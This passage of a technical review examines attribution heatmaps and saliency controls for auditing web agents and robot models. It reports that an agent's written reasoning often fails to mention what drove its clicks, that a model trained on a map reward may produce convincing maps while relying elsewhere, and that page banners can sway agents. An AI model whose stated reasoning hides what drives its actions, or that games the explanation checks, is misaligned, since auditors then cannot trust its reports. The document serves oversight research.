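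Four agents had to find the "best" laptop, headphones, hotel or news article, and could scroll before they clicked. Each agent had 50 trials per variant on each page, for a total of up to 48,000 trials. The researchers recorded how often the agent clicked the restyled item, and used another language model to judge whether the agent's written reasoning mentioned it. The table gives the click rate, with the mention rate in brackets.

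| Agent | Original page | Variant with the most clicks | Item moved to the end of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 7B | 26% (56%) | 24-pixel text: 41% (58%) | 11% (29%) |
| OpenAI CUA | 36% (65%) | Orange background: 50% (67%) | 1% (15%) |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 32% (55%) | Item enlarged 1.5 times: 68% (65%) | 12% (42%) |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 28% (41%) | Green background: 77% (40%) | 3% (33%) |

Colored backgrounds raised the click rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Compared with items shrunk to 0.8 times their original size, the click rate was 12 points higher for items enlarged to 1.2 times and 20 points higher for items enlarged to 1.5 times. Blurring the whole item, including its text, greatly reduced clicks. For OpenAI's agent, even the slightest blur cut the rate from 36% to 6%. Blurring only the product picture usually had little effect, although it cut Qwen's click rate from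 32% to 6%.

Some of these effects are better supported than others. In tests of each variant, six of the seven main background colors passed the usual 0.05 threshold, as did placing the item last in the list and all three levels of blur over the whole item. The largest item size ($p = 0.08$) and a position in the middle of the list ($p = 0.10$) did not. Three of the five text colors passed, although Yu and colleagues describe text color as a minor influence. With about 50 tests, two or three would be expected to pass by chance even if no variant had an effect.

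The agents' choices clearly depended on appearance, since changing an item's background color affected them even though the color has no bearing on whether the laptop is good. But this doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the agents were "predominantly driven by bottom-up visual saliency". Two of the largest drops in click rate came from moving the item to the end of the list, where an agent may never scroll, and from making its text hard to read. A purple background cut GLM's click rate to 6% but raised that of OpenAI's agent to 45%, so a strong color doesn't always attract clicks. The agents may also have learned that shops use colored backgrounds to mark recommended products.

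A saliency model could help separate these explanations. If the agents follow what stands out, the variants that most increase the item's computed saliency should also gain the most clicks. The instruction also matters, because "Find the best laptop" has no single right answer and appearance may only be breaking ties. Asking for the cheapest laptop and coloring a more expensive one would test whether appearance can override the task.

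### What the agents' written reasoning leaves out

Yu and colleagues found that variants with high click rates generally had high mention rates too, and took this as a sign that the agents had noticed the item. But with a green background, GLM clicked the item in 77% of trials and mentioned it in only 40%. In more than a third of trials, then, it clicked the item without naming it in its reasoning, unless the judging model missed the mention. The green background nearly tripled GLM's click rate without raising its mention rate, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the effect.

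An agent could also mention the item without clicking it. When the researchers moved the item to the page header, GLM mentioned it in 92% of trials and clicked it in 14%. The prompt told the agents to begin by listing every item they could see, so a mention may mean only that the agent followed this instruction. A mention is therefore weak evidence of why the agent chose an item.

### Asking models where people look on a screen

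Some of the models behind web agents can roughly predict where people look on an interface. In *UIGaze*, Song, Lee and Seo (2026) gave nine vision-language models 1,980 images of web pages, desktop programs, phone apps and posters. They asked each model for 30 to 50 points where people would look, blurred the points into a map, and compared it with the gaze of 62 people.

| Model | Correlation with gaze over 1 second | Over 7 seconds |
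|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.217 | 0.408 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.227 | 0.344 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.161 | 0.337 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.059 | 0.144 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 0.078 | 0.086 |

Song and colleagues conclude that the models capture how people explore a screen better than where they look first. This may be partly because the prompt asks for 30 to 50 points. A person looks at only a few places in one second, so that many points will suit the more spread-out gaze of seven seconds better, regardless of what the model has learned about attention. Asking for five points and scoring them against the first second of gaze would be a fairer test.

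UI-TARS, a model trained to operate interfaces, came last. The researchers infer that operating an interface and predicting gaze are different abilities. That is plausible, because finding the right button doesn't require knowing what else would catch a person's eye. But UI-TARS would also score badly if it returned too few points or used a different coordinate convention.

Like the points that Qwen and Gemma output in the search study, these are not an attribution map for the model's own clicks. The study also does not show whether 0.408 is a good score. It cites an AUC of 0.878 from earlier work for UMSI, a saliency model retrained on the same gaze data, but did not run UMSI or calculate its correlation. A center blob would also have been a useful comparison.

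### When the attention map chooses the click

In some web agents, the attention map directly determines the action. GUI-Actor, for example, computes attention from a special marker in its output to every patch of the screenshot, then clicks the patch that receives the most. The map therefore accurately shows where the agent clicks, but it doesn't explain why that patch received the most attention.

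Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *V2P*, found that this attention often spread over the background and could be too even across the target, which caused clicks near the target's edge. They trained a model with a penalty for attention outside the target and a reward for attention that peaked at its center. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which has 1,581 tasks from professional software, their model reached 52.5% accuracy, compared with 44.6% for GUI-Actor. On an easier benchmark with larger targets, accuracy rose only from 92.1% to 92.4%.

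The researchers examined 182 cases that the new model got right and GUI-Actor got wrong. They attributed 92 of GUI-Actor's errors to attention on the background and 65 to confusion between the target's center and edge. "Background" covers everything outside the target, including other icons that look like it, so the background errors could come from conspicuous distractions or from a poor understanding of the instruction. Checking whether the wrongly attended patches had higher computed saliency than the target would help distinguish these causes, but Chen and colleagues compared their model only with other agents.

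During training, the researchers rewarded maps with a compact peak on the center of a button, so the better-looking maps are no evidence of how the model recognized the button. The higher accuracy does suggest that the change helped.

### Attention and gradient maps for robots

Robot researchers often judge a map by whether it marks the robot and the object to be handled. *VLA-Trace* (2026) reports that the attention behind two models' actions overlapped more with the robot and the objects together than with the objects alone. But almost any map will overlap more with a larger region. A map that marks a random tenth of the image has an intersection over union of about 0.03 with a region that covers 5% of the image and 0.07 with one that covers 20%.

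The same study found that attention moved from the stove to the moka pot as the robot finished the first part of a task and began the second. This shift is expected if the map reflects the task. But the arm was presumably also moving toward the pot, so a map that reflected only motion might have shifted in the same direction.

Other studies include partial controls. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) subtracts each policy's average attention map over 100 frames from each new map before displaying it. This removes a fixed preference for the center or another part of the picture, but leaves a preference for whatever stands out in the new frame. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trained a robot model to match human gaze and compared it with a model trained on a uniform map. The gaze-trained model had more focused attention. Training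 a third model on a saliency model's output would show whether human gaze contributed anything beyond marking what stands out.

In *STAR* (2026), gradient maps were often weak on the object the robot had to handle, or spread over the robot and the background. The study's method for adjusting the model's internal signals made the action more sensitive to the object's pixels. Removing or moving the object would be a stronger test of whether the action depends on it.

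### The Interventional Significance Score

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, measure how much a robot's planned movement changes when they blur parts of its camera images. They define the Interventional Significance Score (ISS) of a place $i$ as the difference between the policy's distribution over actions with and without the information from that place, added up over the steps of the task:

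$$ISS_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid X_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde X_t^{(i)})\big)\right]$$

Here $X_t$ is everything the policy receives at step $t$, and $\tilde X_t^{(i)}$ is the same input with place $i$ replaced by an average.

Calculating this exactly would take too long, so the researchers use an approximation. They divide the image into a 7-by-7 grid, randomly choose which cells to blur, and repeat this 100 times. If $V$ is the original image, $\tilde V_k$ is blurred version $k$, and $m_{k,i}$ is 1 where the image stays sharp and 0 where it is blurred, the score at one step is

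$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-m_{k,i})\,\big\|\pi(\tilde V_k)-\pi(V)\big\|^2$$

where $N$ is the number of versions, $p$ is the probability that a cell stays sharp, and $\pi$ now stands for the predicted movement. A place scores high if the movement tends to change a lot when that place is blurred.

The squared change can replace the KL divergence if the policy's actions follow a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread $\sigma$, because the divergence between two such distributions with means $\mu$ and $\tilde\mu$ is $\|\mu-\tilde\mu\|^2/2\sigma^2$. This assumption suits a robot with one sensible next movement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it fits poorly if the robot could pass an obstacle on either side, because a single number then mixes the effects on two plans.

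They prove that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many random sets of masks. With only 100 masks, chance can still affect the scores. Each cell's score includes the effect of all the other cells blurred at the same time, and the algorithm divides by the expected number of times a cell is blurred instead of the actual number. With $p = 0.3$, a cell is blurred 70 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. A cell that happens to be blurred more often gets a higher score, typically by 6% or 7%, even if the robot doesn't use it. The algorithm draws the masks once and reuses them at every step, so this error doesn't average out over time.

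ISS does intervene on the image but, like the Atari blur maps, it can miss a robot's dependence on an empty part of a table. Comparing it with a map of local contrast would show how much of the score comes from contrast.

### Whether the Nuisance Mass Ratio predicts generalization

The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) summarizes how much of the high-scoring area is irrelevant to the task. Zhang and colleagues divide each image into the robot itself, the objects and surfaces it needs, and everything else, which they call nuisance. If $H_k$ is the set of highest-scoring places for a cutoff of $k$ percent and $\Omega$ is the nuisance region, then

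$$NMR@k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|H_k \cap \Omega|}{|H_k|}\right]$$

If 30 of the 100 top places are on the wall behind the robot, the ratio is 0.3.

The researchers trained a robot model called π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on these and 23 new ones, with 25 attempts per task for each of five random seeds. It succeeded in 59% of attempts at the trained tasks, 29% at new tasks with similar objects or movements, and 17% at entirely new ones. The ratio had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate, so the robot tended to do worse on tasks where more of the high-scoring area was irrelevant.

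This strong correlation does not yet show that the ratio predicts generalization. It is the strongest result from five cutoffs, and it pools trained and new tasks. If unfamiliar tasks have both higher ratios and lower success, pooling them with the trained tasks could produce much of the correlation. The 205 data points also include each task five times, often with identical success rates. A stronger test would measure the ratio on the trained tasks of several robot models and check whether it predicts which model does best on new tasks.

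Differences between scenes could also make the ratio correlate with failure, even if the map contained no information about the robot. If the nuisance region covers 60% of an image, a random map has a ratio of about 0.6. Scenes with small objects have larger nuisance regions, and small objects may also be harder to handle. Computing the same ratio for a uniform map and a saliency model would test this, since neither depends on the robot model. If their ratios also correlated with failure, the experimenter could control for them with partial correlation.

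Zhang and colleagues compared ISS with only two alternatives, attention weights and the size of each patch's internal signal. They took both from the image encoder, before the model combines the image with the instruction, so neither map could respond to the instruction directly. When the researchers altered the texture, shape or visibility of nuisance regions, changes in the ISS map correlated with changes in the robot's movement at 0.64 to 0.78, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for attention. This test favors ISS because ISS is itself calculated from changes in movement. It also doesn't measure whether the map marks the right places.

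### Following the stages of a navigation instruction

A robot told to "walk past the pool table, then stop in front of the television" should rely on different objects at different times. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining Navigation Decisions* that existing attribution maps change too little as a robot moves from one part of an instruction to the next. Maps from an earlier method had an average cosine similarity of 96.8% across stages, compared with 57.4% for maps from their own method.

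Much of this gap could come from how spread out the maps are. The top 10% of values in the earlier method's maps held 13.5% of the attribution, compared with 10% in a completely even map. Two nearly even maps have a high cosine similarity even if their slight peaks are in different places. The new method's top 10% held 43.4% of the attribution, and this concentration lowers the similarity even if the policy used the same evidence at both stages.

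The new method multiplies attention weights by their gradients for the chosen action, which gives a value for every pair of instruction word and image patch. It estimates which part of the instruction each frame relates to, gives more weight to earlier frames from the same part, and filters out isolated patches with weak links to the instruction. Because the method is designed to make maps follow the instruction, a map that does is weak evidence that the robot followed it. A saliency model's map would also change between stages, because the robot sees a different room.

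Yao and colleagues also tested faithfulness by covering the marked areas and measuring how much less likely the chosen action became. They subtracted the average effect of random masks to remove the general effect of damaging the picture. On the R2R instruction set, their method scored 0.320 and Grad-CAM scored 0.177. On another set, RxR, the scores were 0.285 and 0.278. Their method's lead on RxR was much larger for agreement with objects related to the instruction (0.424 to 0.286), which measures plausibility.

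The stage-matching step improved faithfulness only a little, raising the R2R score from 0.266 to 0.278 when added alone. The spatial filter raised it to 0.308. Masks made by a saliency model would be a harder control than random masks, because they would cover furniture and doorways that any navigating robot might need.

### Rerunning the whole task

A change in a robot's next movement may not affect whether it completes the task. If a blurred image makes the arm drift, the next clear image may let it recover. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) therefore measured how missing information affected the final result. They divided a successful run into phases wherever the robot's movement changed. They then replaced one or more inputs during chosen phases and ran the whole task again, so that each mistake affected what the robot saw next.

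The inputs were an external camera, a camera on the wrist, the robot's sense of its own position, and the instruction. The researchers gave each combination of phase and input a Shapley value, which is the average gain in success from restoring that combination $b$ when others are restored in random order:

$$\phi_b = \mathbb{E}\big[V(P_b \cup \{b\}) - V(P_b)\big]$$

Here $P_b$ is the set restored before $b$, and $V$ is the probability of success. With five phases and four inputs, 128 random orders require 2,688 runs of one task.

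In 25 of 30 simulated tasks, the most important input changed between phases. Kim and Park then replaced the highest-ranked combinations and measured the loss of success. Their ranking scored 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a ranking by immediate change in movement and 0.28 for a random one. The difference between the first two scores matters for ISS, which measures only the immediate change.

Among pairs of inputs where the later one could substitute for the earlier one, the later input helped rescue the task in 81% of cases. In 62.5% of cases, it did so without bringing the robot's arm back toward the path of the successful run.

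These results come from one robot model, with one successful run per task as the reference. Importance is also measured only for each camera as a whole, so the results can't show whether the robot used the cup or the bright wall behind it. A saliency model could not serve as a control here because it ranks places within an image, not between cameras. It would be useful if experimenters replaced individual regions and reran the task, but that would need many more runs.

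### Whether robot models use the instruction

If a robot can guess its task from the scene, its attribution map may stay the same when the instruction changes and still be correct. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested how much two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, depend on the text. Using 10,000 moments from recorded simulated tasks, they kept the images the same and changed the instruction in five ways: synonyms, more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), opposite directions ("right" for "left"), objects that were not in the scene, and no instruction.

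Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction and especially to opposite directions. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect, and for GR00T it mattered about as much as replacing the correct noun with a synonym. So the models use some of the language but may often identify the object from the scene instead. The recorded tasks make this easy because their layouts are limited and their instructions follow templates. The researchers compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so they could tell whether changing the text changed the movement, but not whether the new movement suited the new text.

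To find where the text had its effect, they used **activation patching**. They ran the model with the altered instruction, replaced the signals in one layer with those from the original instruction, and measured how the prediction error changed. This requires a new run for each layer. **Attribution patching** estimates the same effect from a gradient:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{altered}}) \cdot \nabla_{a_{\text{altered}}} M$$

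where $a$ is the layer's signals and $M$ is the prediction error. Like gradient times input, it multiplies a difference by a gradient and assumes that the model responds in a straight line between the two.

The estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the measured effects for GR00T, but only 0.089 for π0.5, indistinguishable from zero. In several layers of π0.5, reversing a direction had an estimated effect near zero but a large measured one. Leaving out the direction changes raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they were not the only problem. A gradient method that works well on one robot model can therefore fail on another, and the only way to find out is to run the real intervention.

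Wulff and Cangelosi changed only text and made no image maps, so they did not need a saliency model. An experimenter could extend their method to images by naming a different object that is on the table, then checking whether the map shifts when the robot's reach changes.

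## Using attribution maps in an audit of a vision-based agent

An auditor uses a heatmap to make judgments such as whether the model is right or what it will do next. Researchers have tested how well people make such judgments, mostly with image classifiers. Two large studies from 2021 also gave some participants maps made without the classifier, which shows how much of the benefit any heatmap would provide.

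### Whether heatmaps help people judge a model

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people whether a classifier's label for a photo was correct. Everyone saw the photo, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small area that best supports the label. Others saw a map from a program that finds the salient object in a photo without using the classifier. Still others saw the three most similar training photos with that label. The classifier had labeled a third of the photos correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third. The researchers had altered the rest almost invisibly to make the classifier fail.

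| Shown with the label | Everyday photos | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training photos | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday photos, the differences between the three heatmaps were not significant. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation than with the confidence alone.

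The heatmaps seemed more helpful when the analysis excluded the altered photos and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs. On everyday photos, people then beat an automatic confidence cutoff by 4 percentage points without a heatmap and by 6 to 8 points with one. But the salient-object map also produced a gain in that range, so the extra improvement need not have come from information about the classifier.

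Automatic scores predicted these results poorly. For each photo, Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy with the map's pointing-game result and two measures of the map's overlap with a human-drawn box. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on everyday photos. For Grad-CAM on dog photos and extremal perturbation on both sets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

A faithful map may not help with this task, since a classifier can base its answer on the right part of a dog and still get the breed wrong. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used a task closer to an audit, asking 1,150 people to predict a classifier's answers, including its mistakes. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. They saw heatmaps only while studying.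 A control group saw maps from a low-level saliency model.

In the first of three tasks, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. The second used two families of leaves that people can't tell apart by shape, and the third used two species of fox that the classifier often confused. The scores below compare each group's accuracy with that of people who saw no heatmaps, so 1 means no benefit.

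| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

By the last round of the husky task, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9% for people without maps and 61.4% for the saliency group. The classifier relied on the background while the animal stood out, so an attribution map could reveal something that a saliency model would miss. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which parts of an image the classifier used but not which features it detected there, so it helps little when the marked parts of both animals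 look alike.

The leaf result is less certain. Three methods did significantly better than no map, but the paper doesn't report tests against the saliency group, and each group had only about 30 people.

Deletion scores did not predict which methods would help. On the husky and leaf tasks, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. The deletion test may be at fault, because its rankings depend on how the deleted pixels are filled in. Six methods are also too few to support a firm conclusion.

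Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by constructing the maps themselves. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes by a peak or a valley in one short stretch. The heatmap covered the right stretch fully or overlapped it by 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted 69.0% of the AI's answers with fully correct maps, and 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% as the overlap fell. Guessing would give 50%. Correctness mattered when people had nothing else to rely on, and a map that was 70% right was almost useless. Even with fully correct maps, only 14 of 51 people could name the pattern the AI used.

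The evidence for attribution maps is most favorable when the task is finding a bias. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of image heatmaps, 47 of which included a comparison without heatmaps. Of these, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm; many studies reported more than one result. Heatmaps also made people more likely to agree with a model when it was wrong. Professional developers used them to form hypotheses about faults, but sometimes stopped looking after finding one.

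Some recent papers still evaluate maps mainly by how good they seem to people, without testing whether people understood the model. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate whether the maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked 43 people to name objects from masked photos, then to choose the clearest and most accurate heatmap.

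People's confidence in their understanding of a model can also be misleading. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) studied how well 377 people understood the internal features of six vision transformers. People were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, but they agreed least about what those features represented and were worst at predicting where the features would respond. An audit team can check its understanding by predicting the agent's next actions before seeing them.

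### Training a model to produce good maps

Developers can also train a model to produce the maps that an auditor hopes to see. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Saliency-R1* with a model that reasons in writing before it answers questions about images. They used 8,080 questions for which people had drawn a box around the relevant part of the image. The model wrote several answers to each question, and training favored those with the highest reward. One part of the reward was for a correct answer, one for the right format, and one for the share of the attribution map $M$ inside the box:

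$$R_{\text{map}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{box}} M_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{image}} M_i}$$

The map adds up how much each image patch contributes directly to the answer's words by way of the written reasoning.

With the training, the larger of the two models improved on nine of ten benchmarks, although some of the gain came from an earlier stage of training on written reasoning. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 1.5 points higher with the map reward than without it. Fel (2024) also reports in the thesis *Sparks of Explainability* that training vision models to imitate human explanations raised their accuracy.

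The maps also improved. The share inside the boxes rose from 19.3% to 30.1% on held-out questions, though training without the map reward had already raised it to 25.3%. Twelve volunteers rated the new maps 4.5 out of 5 on average, up from 3.6 for the original model's maps. Scoring a center blob and a saliency model on the same boxes would show whether 30.1% is high.

Training can raise the map reward in two ways. The model can come to rely more on the boxed region, as the researchers intended, or its internal signals can change so that the formula attributes more of the answer to the boxed patches while the answer still depends on the background. The second is possible because patches exchange information inside the network, so a patch in the box can carry information about something outside it. Gong and colleagues accept that counting only direct contributions may make the map less faithful,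 but they cite earlier work that found indirect contributions to be small. That finding could stop holding once a model is trained on the formula.

After such training, a high score from the same formula mainly confirms that the training worked and is no longer independent evidence that the model relies on the region people marked. A map that still highlights the background would be more informative. A milder version of this problem arises when a developer trains several agents and keeps the one with the best-looking maps.

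An intervention that was not part of the reward can still provide independent evidence. Gong and colleagues added visual noise inside or outside the boxes and measured accuracy. Noise inside the boxes lowered the trained model's accuracy by 16.4 points at the lower noise level and 25.5 at the higher one, compared with 10.0 and 20.3 for the original model, so the trained model seems to depend more on the boxed regions. Noise outside the boxes lowered accuracy by 8.0 and 15.4 points for the trained model and by 6.9 and 15.4 for the original. Gong and colleagues report that the trained model was less affected by this background noise, but its accuracy was higher only because it started higher. Repeating the test on the model trained without the map reward would show how much of the change came from that reward.

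### The audit step by step

1. Name the action to explain and a plausible alternative, such as buying one kettle and not another. Elisha and colleagues treat "why this?" and "why this rather than that?" as separate questions that need separate maps. For the second, the auditor can explain the difference between the two actions' scores, $S_a(x) - S_b(x)$, which removes anything that raises both scores equally.
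2. Compute the attribution map and the image-only controls on the same frame, with the same resolution and a suitable blur for each. Record how much of each map falls on the regions of interest, and how much of the screen those regions cover.
3. Change the instruction while keeping the screen fixed, and record both the map and the action. Include a reworded version of the original instruction for comparison.
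4. Randomize the weights, if they are available, and check whether the map changes.
5. Alter the region that the map marks most, an equally salient region that it leaves unmarked, and the region that should decide the task. Run the unedited screen just as often, because many agents vary from run to run.
6. Report all the results together, including those that showed no effect. A heatmap on its own can persuade readers of something that the other tests contradict.

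If an agent reasons in writing before it clicks, the text may name the chosen item before the agent outputs any coordinates. An attribution map for the click may then highlight only that item's button, regardless of why the agent chose it. The auditor should instead compute the map for the word with which the agent first commits to an item, and have the agent write its reasoning again from scratch after each edit to the image.

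An outside auditor can do much of this without the weights:

| Task | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Compute image-only controls | The screenshots |
| Change the instruction or the screen and count the actions | The agent's outputs |
| Make a map by covering or blurring regions | Outputs, preferably with the probability of each action |
| Make a map from gradients or attention | The weights, or software that exposes the internal signals |
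| Randomize the weights | The weights |

The interventions, which show what the agent depends on, need only outputs. Weights are needed mainly to test the attribution method.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor tells an agent to buy the cheapest of five kettles. A bright banner at the top of the page calls one of them "our favorite" without giving its price. That kettle happens to be the cheapest, and the agent buys it. The banner covers 12% of the screen but has 45% of the attribution map's total, while the prices have 6%. In a map from GBVS, which computes saliency from the image alone, the banner has 41% of the total.

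The agent made the right purchase, but it may have compared the prices or followed the advertisement. The table shows two invented sets of results. A choice counts as changed if the agent does not buy the kettle it usually buys on the unedited page.

| Test | Agent compares prices | Agent follows the banner |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the map on the banner | 45% | 45% |
| Same share when told to buy the most expensive | 43% | 43% |
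| Correct purchases when told to buy the most expensive | 18 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Choice changed on the unedited page | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Choice changed with the banner hidden | 1 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Choice changed with an equally salient photo hidden | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Choice changed with the prices hidden | 16 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The map is misleading in the first column. Hiding the banner makes no measurable difference to the agent's choice, while hiding the prices changes it about as often as guessing among five kettles would. The agent is working correctly, so someone who trusted the map would wrongly report a fault.

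In the second column, the map is right, and the fault lies with the agent. Hiding the banner leaves the prices visible, yet the agent usually buys something else. The photo is a useful check because hiding it changes the page just as noticeably but has little effect on what the agent buys. To confirm the fault, the auditor could make the banner advertise a more expensive kettle and see whether the agent buys that one.

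The map is the same in both columns, so the auditor can't use it to distinguish the careful agent from the faulty one. Even where the map is right, GBVS marked the banner nearly as strongly without access to the agent. To find out whether the attribution method adds anything, the auditor would need many pages, with the banner mattering on only some of them, and could then use partial correlation to control for saliency.

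### Cost, sample size and edited screens

Twenty runs are enough to detect a large effect. A difference between 1 and 12 changed choices out of 20 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand audits. But twenty runs are not enough to establish that the banner has no effect. With 1 change in 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.1% to 25%. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 15% takes about 140 runs per condition.

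To handle this problem, Baer and colleagues decided in advance that a loss of ten percentage points would matter, then tested whether their data ruled out a loss that large. When they compared fully correct maps with 85% correct ones, the data neither established a loss nor ruled out one of that size, so they called the result inconclusive. An auditor who finds no effect can apply the same test.

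Repeated runs on one page also show only how the agent handles that page. In a pilot for their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues found that testing more features gave more stable estimates for a model than testing each feature more often. The same probably holds for web pages, so an auditor should learn more about an agent from a few runs on each of a hundred pages than from hundreds of runs on one.

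Running the agent will probably take most of the computing time. The original page, two other instructions and three edits make six conditions. At 20 runs each, that is 120 runs per page, or 6,000 for fifty pages. Gong and colleagues needed between 2.3 and 5.6 seconds per map with five methods on a single graphics card, including the time to produce the answer. Perturbation maps take much longer. One that uses 100 masks needs 100 runs, nearly as many as all the tests on a page, so an auditor without the weights may do better to skip the map and edit the likely regions directly.

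Tests with people cost more per result but can be affordable. Colin and colleagues spent about $50 to test one attribution method on one task in their 2021 study.

Edits can also change the agent's behavior just by making the screen look strange. On a web page, the auditor can avoid leaving a gray rectangle by editing the page itself. But deleting the banner would move every kettle up, and position affected clicks in Yu and colleagues' experiments, so the auditor can replace the banner with a plain panel of the same size. Removing the prices also makes the page look odd, and the agent might scroll, open a product page or ask the user for help. The auditor should count these responses separately from buying a different kettle.

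Swapping the prices of two kettles is often better than hiding them. The page still looks normal, and the auditor knows that a careful agent should buy the kettle that is now the cheapest. The auditor can do the same with a robot by moving real objects or changing their labels instead of editing the camera image.
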